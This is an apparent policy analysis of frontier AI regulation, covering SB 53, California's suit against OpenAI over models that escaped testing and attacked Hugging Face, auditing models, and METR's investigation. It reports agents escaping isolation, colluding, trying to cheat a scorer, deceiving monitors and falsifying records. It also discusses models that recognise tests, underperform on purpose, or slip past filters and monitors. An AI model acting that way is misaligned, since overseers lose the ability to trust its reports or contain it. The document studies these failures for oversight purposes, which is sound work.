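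OpenAI has to explain the missing tiers if the Governance Framework is binding, and defend its reading of the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex if the Preparedness Framework is binding. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex before the Governance Framework existed, so that framework cannot settle the February dispute.

The Preparedness Framework might also be too narrow to satisfy SB 53 by itself. OpenAI wrote it for harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law could therefore cover a risk of 200 deaths that the framework does not address.

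Which documents are binding also matters for other developers. Gallagher describes Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework as much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. If only the framework is binding, SB 53 did not apply when Anthropic removed the pledge to pause from its voluntary policy. If the voluntary policy is binding too, SB 53 required Anthropic to publish the new text and its reasons, which it did, but still allowed it to drop the pledge.

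SB 53 prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever the statement appears and whichever document is binding. A company that falsely claims to have followed its voluntary policy could break this rule if the claim is about catastrophic risk and the good-faith exception does not apply.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident

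In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face's systems over about two and a half days. On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53.

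California has sued OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the same two claims and reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. Those penalties come from the Unfair Competition Law, so the state does not appear to be seeking the $1 million penalties available under SB 53. It could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a breach of another law can count as an "unlawful" business practice.

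The complaint uses OpenAI's public promises mainly as evidence of deception. It alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it robustly monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. The state calls these assurances misleading because OpenAI removed protections during testing, overlooked signs in the preceding weeks that models had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

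This last allegation resembles a breach of SB 53, but an internal policy is not necessarily the published framework that SB 53 makes binding. By suing over deception, the state can avoid establishing which framework binds OpenAI. It has to show that the company's assurances, wherever they appeared, were likely to mislead people. The federal rules on deceptive practices work similarly.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". International Business Times UK notes that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

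OpenAI says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reproduces a longer statement in which the company says it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems during tests, which supports OpenAI's claim that the problem is not unique to it but does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. No court had ruled on either claim when the reports on the suit appeared.

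The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI responded to subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. Unlike the EU's AI Act, SB 53 gives its enforcer no special power to demand test results or inspect a model, so Bonta's office had to rely on its general investigative powers.

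### Why the state might prefer older laws

SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the attack. There are no public reports that it killed or injured anyone, or caused damage on the scale of a catastrophe, so only the fourth kind of critical incident could easily apply, in which a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI, not just that they broke out of a test. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". OpenAI could reply that any deception did not show such a risk.

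The duty to comply with a policy is broader, because a developer can break it without any incident. But SB 53's remedy for such a breach is a fine after the event. The laws in the complaint allow a court to do more:

| Legal basis | What the state would have to show | What it could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: compliance | OpenAI broke its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 53: statements | OpenAI made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance | Up to $1 million per violation |
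| SB 53: incidents | OpenAI failed to report a critical safety incident | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Unfair Competition Law | OpenAI's practices were unlawful, unfair or fraudulent | Court orders, repayment and $2,500 per violation |
| Public nuisance | OpenAI's testing endangers a considerable number of people | An order to end the danger |

A court order could restrict how OpenAI tests its models, which might cost the company far more than a fine. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. This would directly reduce the gain from a breach, though it would be hard to calculate how much OpenAI earned by testing its models carelessly.

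The fines could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control against each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000. But California courts can also count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading brochures and other communications about pelvic mesh implants.

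The older laws use broad terms such as "unfair" and "public nuisance," so a developer cannot easily tell in advance which precautions would be enough. SB 53 gives clearer notice because it holds a company to rules that the company wrote, but a court applying the older laws can decide that those rules were inadequate.

### Attempts to replace or override state laws

Developers benefit from having one set of rules to follow instead of several. In August 2025, before SB 53 passed, OpenAI (2025) sent California a letter asking it to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The legislature accepted only a narrow version of this idea. The Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of California's, as long as the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that chooses this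 option and breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53. The exemption does not cover the duty to publish and follow a safety policy.

Federal politicians have tried to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. On 20 March 2026, the White House published recommendations for Congress that, according to Gallagher, called for pre-empting state AI laws but proposed no federal requirements for safety policies, independent verification or minimum standards.

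A presidential order or recommendation cannot repeal a state law. Congress would have to pass a statute that overrides SB 53, or a court would have to find that SB 53 conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution, for example with the constitutional limits on compelled speech. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law or with a contract between a developer and the federal government.

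How much state law a federal statute would override depends on its wording. A federal ban on state laws aimed specifically at AI could end the duty to publish and follow a safety policy, but leave general laws on deception and public nuisance in place. California could then no longer require a developer to make promises about safety, but it could still sue if the developer made misleading ones.

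## Who can check whether a developer follows its policy?

California can fine a developer that breaks its own safety policy, but only if someone discovers the violation. Most of the evidence is inside the company, in test results, staff messages and unreleased models. Outsiders who gain access can test a model, audit whether the company followed its policy, or judge whether the policy is good enough. These tasks require different evidence and skills.

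A policy might promise to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and to add strong filters if it could help a novice make one.

| Task | Question in this example | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Could the model help a novice, and do the filters stop it? | The model, with and without its filters, ideally before release |
| Auditing compliance | Did the company run the tests on the version it released, and act on the results? | Dated test records, internal messages, interviews with staff, a list of models in internal use |
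| Judging adequacy | Is this the right threshold, and are the filters strong enough? | The full policy and the company's risk estimates |

A developer with a weak policy can pass a compliance audit, as chemical companies could when they set themselves easy targets. A developer can also fail an audit even if its model is harmless, for example by skipping a test it promised to run. Judging whether a policy is adequate is partly political, because an expert can estimate how often a filter will fail but has no special authority to decide how much of that risk the public should bear.

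Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest to check. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal OpenAI model, so an evaluator with access only to OpenAI's public products could not have tested it.

### Who can do the checking

| Checker | What they can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Potentially everything, all year | Senior managers control its budget and its staff's careers |
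| Hired auditor | Whatever the contract covers | Wants the company to hire it again |
| Embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company | Daily work, staff and unreleased models, if the company agrees | The company can withdraw access unless a law or contract prevents it |
| Government institute | Models that developers share, or whatever the law lets it demand | Needs scarce experts, and often the developer's consent |
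| Whistleblower | Whatever the job exposes, including what managers hide | Sees only part of the company and risks a career |

Internal auditors and embedded evaluators are best placed to audit compliance, because they can watch staff make decisions instead of reconstructing those decisions later from records. A government institute is better placed to test for weapons risks, where the relevant knowledge may be secret. Whistleblowers can reveal records that a company has withheld from everyone else, but a regulator cannot plan when they will come forward.

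These checkers can also check one another. In Braithwaite's scheme, a company's own compliance group does most of the inspecting, and government inspectors audit the group. The companies that signed the White House accord promised a similar arrangement with an internal team and an outside auditor, but without a public authority overseeing them.

### When a company chooses and pays its auditor

An auditor who reports a failure may lose the client, while one known for leniency attracts more clients. If the client and the auditor agree on the result beforehand, the auditor can also skip most of the work and charge less. The best evidence on how much these incentives matter and how to fix them comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

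In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a certified audit firm, which measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for filing false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably inventing readings. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

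Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a reformed system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the audit found.
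3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these "back-checks" would happen, but not where.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

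Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine particles in chimney smoke. Back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not low enough to look suspicious.

| | Plants that chose their auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share of readings within the limit according to auditors, compared with back-checks (all pollutants) | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
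| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that back-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement was not simply due to better firms joining the new scheme.

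Plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the others. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group influenced the estimate, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings.

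Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases with pollution more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases with pollution up to one and a half times the limit. Plants responded to honest reports when they expected the regulator to act on them.

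The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues expected some of them to fail alone. An auditor with higher pay and no back-checks could simply keep the money, and one who faced back-checks but still had to please clients would have reason to stay lenient. There is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect, because reported pollution jumped in the reformed group when pay began to depend on accuracy. The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and a tentative estimate put the benefits at $7,300.

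### What may not carry over to AI

In the Gujarat experiment, a second team could check the first team's measurements because each pollutant had a legal limit and both teams used the same methods. A policy that promises to make risks "sufficiently minimized" sets no limit that a second team could measure against. Even when a policy sets a clear threshold, two capable teams may get different results because one is better at drawing out a model's abilities.

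Back-checks would work better for the parts of a policy that produce a definite record. If a developer keeps a copy of every model it tests, a second team could later repeat a random sample of the tests on that copy. Suppose the team repeats each test with a probability of 20%, and ten of the developer's results are false. The chance that it repeats at least one of these is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89%. The EU's Code of Practice moves a little in this direction by requiring developers to send the AI Office random samples of what went into and came out of their models during tests. But an official who reads a sample is checking the developer's record, while Gujarat's colleges took new measurements.

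Random assignment is also easier in a larger market. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, and measuring water pollution is a standard skill. But few organisations can test frontier models, and a new auditor might need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in industries where they have a lot to learn about each client, though this also gives them more time to become friendly with the people they audit. A central fund would be easier to copy than random assignment, because a regulator could charge every developer a fee and pay the auditors itself.

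Gujarat's regulator could also penalize a plant after a bad report. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the study. If an honest auditor reports that a developer has broken its policy and nobody acts, the developer has little reason to change. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors too.

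### Paid audits of online platforms

Very large platforms choose and pay their own auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act. The first audit reports came out in late 2024, and large accounting firms wrote many of them. The overall opinion is hard to interpret because it is negative if the auditor finds even one failed duty. Readers have to check the findings on each duty to tell a minor lapse from a failure to control a serious risk.

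Earlier that year, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann explained in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) why such audits might be shallow. The law requires platforms to assess the risks of their algorithms but does not prescribe methods for studying systems that change constantly. Terzis and colleagues warned that traditional auditors could use standardised procedures instead of the methods researchers had spent almost a decade developing, and that tight deadlines and chains of subcontractors could weaken the work further. These were predictions about the industry, not findings about the completed audits.

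A platform can also comply with the audit rules without fixing a problem, because the rules let it reject the auditor's recommendations if it explains why. Meta had to commission yearly audits, but the Commission still brought a case against it over scam advertisements. The auditors may have found the problem and criticised Meta without being able to make it act.

The DSA also gives access to platform data to researchers whom the platform neither selects nor pays. Terzis and colleagues say these researchers have powers similar to an auditor's, but only for particular projects. They can investigate one risk in depth and might find a problem that a yearly audit of every duty missed.

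### Six days inside OpenAI

In July and August 2026, two researchers from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating how its models came to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the limits of their access.

| Open to the investigators | Closed to them or outside the agreed scope |
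|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts of what AI agents did, including their written reasoning | The main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted |
| More than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged | Direct access to data in OpenAI's systems |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | How training had produced the behaviour |
| Extra data on request | Whether safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate |

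The transcripts made it possible to study why the agents acted as they did, which nobody could have learned from the public product. OpenAI had given many of them hacking exercises that were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and around 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could cheat it. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

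More access also improved the findings. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board, and they substantially revised their report. An auditor who had accepted the company's first selection could not have known how much was missing.

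The agreement set seven questions for the investigation. Almost all were about what the agents did and why, and none were about whether OpenAI had followed its safety policy. The report therefore cannot settle California's allegation that the company broke its internal policies.

OpenAI provided computing credits that METR values at about $400,000, but did not pay for the work. It could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the investigators' private report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

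METR also discloses a subtler conflict of interest, which is that it depends on good relations with developers. Its staff worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. METR needs to be invited back, much as Gujarat's auditors needed to be rehired. Refusing a fee does not remove that pressure, but a legal right of access would.

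Unlike Gujarat's back-checkers, the investigators had transcripts too long for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot. A future auditor may have to check whether the model, as well as the company, has tampered with the evidence.

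METR calls this an excellent precedent, but a reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested that the law might have to require this after serious incidents.

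According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to go further and find out whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see decisions as staff make them and would not have to wait to be invited in after something goes wrong.

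In nuclear power, the closest parallel to embedded evaluators is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, who work permanently at the plants but answer to a federal regulator. If an AI company chooses its evaluators, can dismiss them at any time and approves what they publish, they have the same reasons for caution as METR did. They would be more independent if an outside body appointed them for a fixed period and they could report a breach to a regulator without the company's permission. They would also need access to models in training and internal use, because otherwise the company could show them only finished products.

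### Private regulators that compete

Governments could also license private bodies to do the checking. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed this in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government decides what results it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Every company must choose a regulator but can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, which gives them a reason to invent better methods, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems.

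Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adapts the idea for American developers and makes it voluntary:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each body publishes safety and security standards.
3. A developer can choose a body, which certifies that it meets the standards and audits it once a year.
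4. A certified developer gains protection from tort claims, which are lawsuits for compensation, over harm that users cause by misusing its models.
5. The body can withdraw this protection if the developer stops complying, and the commission can revoke the licence of a negligent body.

The protection does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also does not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when a model escapes from a secure environment inside the company. A developer whose model attacked another company during a test could therefore still face a lawsuit. Ball also suggests a weaker version in which full protection ends above a certain level of harm, for example $500 million in property damage.

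Ball argues that AI will be a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and nobody can sue a telephone company because a fraudster used its network. Lawsuits are also a slow and inconsistent way to set standards, since juries award very different sums for similar harm and only about half of the money reaches victims. Critics can answer that a developer decides how its model responds to a dangerous request, whereas a telephone company doesn't decide what callers say. The threat of lawsuits is one of the few pressures on developers, although it is weakest for catastrophes.

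The most serious objection is that private regulators would compete by being lenient. Ball answers that when a private body loses its licence, all of its clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Careful developers would therefore avoid a body known to be lenient with careless ones. Like INPO's members, developers would have a stake in one another's conduct.

An invented example shows how likely revocation would have to be. Suppose protection from lawsuits is worth $50 million a year to a developer. Meeting a strict body's standards costs $40 million, and meeting a lenient body's costs $5 million. If the strict body never loses its licence, the developer gains $10 million by choosing it. If q is the probability that the lenient body loses its licence and the developer loses that year's protection, the lenient body is the better choice as long as

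(1 − q) × 50 − 5 > 10

which is true whenever q is below 70%. If revocation also shut the developer out of every other scheme for long enough to cost it $250 million of protection in total, a probability above 14% would be enough to deter it.

Those probabilities may be hard to reach. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct. A commission might hesitate to strip several major developers of protection over harm caused by one of them. A private body could then remain somewhat lax for years without much risk.

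The Gujarat experiment suggests two safeguards against lenient private regulators. Assigning regulators at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one, but it would also end the competition that Hadfield, Clark and Ball want. Back-checks would preserve more of that competition, because developers could still choose their regulator. The government would repeat a random sample of each regulator's tests and publish how often the results matched. Regulators could then compete on accuracy as well as price, but the government would need its own experts to repeat the tests.

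### New audit laws in California and Illinois

California has adopted part of the licensing idea. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law concerns "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess AI systems. The state's Government Operations Agency must certify such organisations by 1 January 2028, according to Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source, and Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published his proposal.

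SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law, which could give the Attorney General evidence that SB 53 does not provide. Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. This makes it easier to find out who an auditor is and what standards the auditor has to meet.

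Illinois's SB 315 requires the developers it covers to have annual audits from 2028, which should create steady demand for auditors. Gujarat also required annual audits of industrial plants, used certified auditors and limited how long they could serve the same client. Its audits were still unreliable until someone other than the plant chose the auditor, paid the fee and repeated some of the measurements.

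## Where does the comparison with platform regulation hold, and where does it fail?

Regulators of online platforms and of frontier AI developers face similar problems. In both industries, a few large companies write rules that affect people who had no say in them. Meta's rules determine what billions of people can post, and OpenAI's determine how much its models will help a stranger work with a dangerous virus. The companies know far more about their products than any regulator does, and those products may change before officials can finish a detailed rule. Lawmakers have therefore mostly regulated how the companies make decisions, while leaving the decisions themselves to the companies.

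The two industries also have a similar history. According to Terzis and colleagues, social media platforms regulated themselves for more than a decade. Governments first made platforms liable for illegal content they had been told about, and later required them to look for risks themselves. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023, for example, requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that their services, including their algorithms, spread illegal content. Frontier developers moved faster, from the first voluntary policy in September 2023 to legal duties in the EU in August 2025.

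AI regulators have the advantage of overseeing far fewer companies than platform regulators do. The British government expected its Online Safety Act to cover about 25,000 firms, whereas only about a dozen frontier developers have published safety policies.

### Tools that carry over

Risk assessment carries over most easily from platform regulation, because it already concerns the company's own products. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers are expected to find, analyse and reduce risks in much the same way as platforms are under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

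A duty to give reasons for policy changes works for both platforms and frontier AI developers because anyone can compare the old text with the new. It discourages companies from changing a policy without announcing it, but they can still make a bad change if they explain it.

The DSA's system of vetted researchers would need more adaptation. A university team could apply to see a developer's test records on one risk, such as a model helping with cyberattacks. But Terzis and colleagues find it unclear whether the DSA's right to data extends to a platform's infrastructure, and an AI researcher might need to run the model itself, sometimes without its filters, so researchers would need security checks as well as academic independence. California's SB 53 gives researchers no comparable right to data.

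The DSA also requires platforms to give priority to reports of illegal content from "trusted flaggers", which are expert organisations. A biosecurity laboratory could have a similar role for AI, with a right to a prompt answer when it reports that a model gives dangerous help.

Aviation is a better model than platform law for AI incident reporting because it has a general system for reporting near misses. The DSA has no such system, though it requires platforms to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The DSA also provides for voluntary crisis protocols, which platforms and the European Commission would prepare for emergencies such as wars and pandemics. AI developers could prepare a similar plan for the theft of a dangerous model. When Interface reviewed the DSA's protocols in November 2025, nobody had activated one, so there is no evidence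 of how well they work.

### A safety policy restrains its author

Most platform rules restrain users, so Meta loses very little when it removes an abusive post. An AI developer's safety policy restrains the developer itself, and enforcing it may mean delaying its own product. The developer therefore has a conflict of interest that a platform largely avoids when it judges a dispute between users.

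Defenders of the comparison can answer that safety policies should be compared with the DSA's duties on systemic risk. These duties restrain the platform itself, because Meta earns money from the scam advertisements that the Commission wants it to stop. This is a good answer, but it makes the comparison less encouraging. The parts of platform regulation that work best for users, such as notices and appeals, are the least like a safety policy. The closest part is the yearly risk cycle, which in the Commission's preliminary view did not make Meta deal properly with those advertisements.

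Finance is a closer comparison. A bank limits how much its traders may risk, and in good years those limits cost it profit. Regulators supplement these internal limits by requiring the bank to hold a minimum amount of capital, however safe its own calculations make it look.

### Nobody receives notice of a skipped test

A user who appeals the removal of a post knows what happened and wants the post back. Regulators can also use thousands of these appeals to see where a platform makes mistakes. If an AI developer skips a test of whether its model can help someone make biological weapons, the general public is at risk, but no one tells them the test was skipped.

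Victims on platforms often do not learn which check the platform failed to make either. But a pensioner who loses her savings to a fake investment advertisement knows she has lost the money and can report the fraud, so evidence of the failure builds up. A skipped safety test may cause no harm for years and then contribute to a catastrophe. Until then, only the developer's staff are likely to know about it.

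American law requires companies to register many clinical trials in a public database when the trials begin and to post the results later, so anyone can see when a result is missing. Before it finishes training a model, an AI developer could likewise register the tests it plans to run on it. An entry such as "help for novices with biological weapons, due before release" would give attackers nothing useful, and anyone could see if the result was still missing on release day.

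A developer could leave the tests it expects to fail out of a register, unless a regulator specifies some that every developer must include. Someone also has to act when results are late or missing, as drug companies' trial results often have been.

### Harm can come before release

A new feature on a social network cannot do much damage until people use it, but an AI model can do damage during training or internal use, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face. Thieves can also steal a model before its release. A report due on the day of release may therefore come too late.

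Lawmakers can apply the same tools before release, and SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already cover some risks that arise then. But outsiders can see when a launch happens, and no earlier event inside a laboratory is visible in the same way. A law would have to choose other events, such as the start of a large training run, the first time a model can reach the internet, or the first day that staff use it for their own work. The regulator would also need a way to learn that these events had happened.

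Nuclear power is a better comparison than platforms for dangers that arise during training, before a model is released. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986 during a safety test. An American operator needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before it loads fuel, well before it sells electricity. Neither the EU nor California requires a developer to get permission for a training run. Requiring a licence for every run would delay many harmless experiments, so the comparison supports early checks only for the few runs likely to produce a dangerous model.

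### What disclosure gives to attackers

Any published rule helps people who want to get around it. A spammer who learns that a platform blocks accounts for sending 100 messages an hour will send 99, but the platform can delete the messages later and change the limit. If someone learns which wording gets a question about a pathogen past a model's filter, the developer can fix the filter but cannot take back the answer.

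Publishing test results can be dangerous too. If a developer reports that its model guided novices through all ten steps in making a toxin except the sixth, an attacker would know which step to ask a human expert about. Details of how a company guards its model weights would also help a thief.

But a company can use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing facts, and readers cannot tell what it has redacted. Secrecy also keeps out researchers who might find a flaw before an attacker does. The danger to the public justifies withholding a filter's settings, but not the fact that the developer never tested the filter.

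Regulators can give different readers different amounts of detail:

| Reader | What they could receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The thresholds, which tests the developer ran, whether the model crossed a threshold, and who checked |
| The regulator | Full results, the reasoning behind the decision to release, and the reasons for each redaction |
| Evaluators with security clearance | The dangerous questions and answers, and the details of the safeguards |

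The DSA, the EU's Code and SB 53 already separate what the public sees from what officials can see or what the company must keep on file. LawAI, an American legal research institute, points out that letting companies redact trade secrets also makes it harder for them to claim that the state has taken their property, although it may reduce transparency.

Nuclear power is a better comparison for this problem than social media. American nuclear regulators publish a great deal about reactor safety but keep the plans for guarding reactors secret. This lets a power company keep its guards' schedule secret while the public can still learn about a broken pump.

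### Counting mistakes and counting disasters

Platform auditors can learn a lot from a sample. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 randomly chosen moderation decisions and finds that 50, or 5%, were wrong. With 95% confidence, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points, so the platform's true error rate is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. The platform makes millions of decisions, so the auditor can take another sample next month and see whether the rate has fallen.

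Disasters caused by AI models are too rare for this method. Suppose developers have released 50 models without a disaster, and each release carried the same independent risk, p. The probability of 50 safe releases in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

With 95% confidence, the perfect record therefore shows only that the risk per release is below about 6%. If the risk really were 5.8%, the chance of at least one disaster in the next ten releases would be about 45%. Developers would need a much longer record to rule out smaller risks:

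| Releases without a disaster | Highest risk per release consistent with the record (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Even these figures are too optimistic. Newer models are more capable, so 50 safe releases of older models may be weak evidence that the next one will be safe. The releases are not independent either, because developers use similar methods and could all make the same mistake.

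Regulators do not have to wait for disasters, however. Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a meltdown from the failure rates of individual parts. If a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and a separate monitoring system misses 10% of those, only one dangerous request in 1,000 gets past both. An auditor can measure such rates with ordinary samples. But this calculation assumes that the monitor's miss rate stays at 10% under attack. A request disguised well enough to get past the filter may also get past the monitor, so the combined failure rate could be close to 1%.

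Aviation regulators also learn from near misses. Suppose 50 releases included four serious near misses, and experts think 2% of such events would turn into disasters. The estimated risk is then 0.08 × 0.02, or 0.16% per release. This estimate depends on the experts' 2%, which cannot be checked against the record, even though the result looks far more precise than "below 6%". Both methods are still more informative than an absence of disasters, and both require developers to record and report small failures.

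### Models that behave differently when tested

Unlike a post on a platform, a model may behave differently when an auditor examines it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. They warned that developers could therefore miss dangerous abilities before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have been looking for such a loophole.

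Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in them. Testers will see it misbehave in only 1% of their tests. If they run 1,000 tests, their margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, so they will report a rate of between 0.4% and 1.6%. Running more tests will narrow that range around 1% without bringing it any closer to the true rate of 10%.

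A model could also do badly on purpose on a capability test. The developer would then conclude that the model had not reached a capability threshold, so the policy would not require extra safeguards. An auditor might still find that the developer had run every promised test and reported every result honestly.

A model that hides its abilities poses a more serious problem than the hidden information on platforms. Meta knows things about its advertising system that the European Commission does not, but the Commission can order Meta to disclose them. An AI developer may not know about its model's hidden abilities either, in which case a duty to disclose will not help.

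Developers can respond by making tests look more like real work, reading the model's written reasoning, and comparing its behavior in tests and in real use. In the example above, a random sample of real tasks would reveal the 10% rate. A large difference between the two rates would be a reason to distrust the tests. But developers can make this comparison only once the model is in use, which may be too late for the worst risks, such as the model helping a terrorist.

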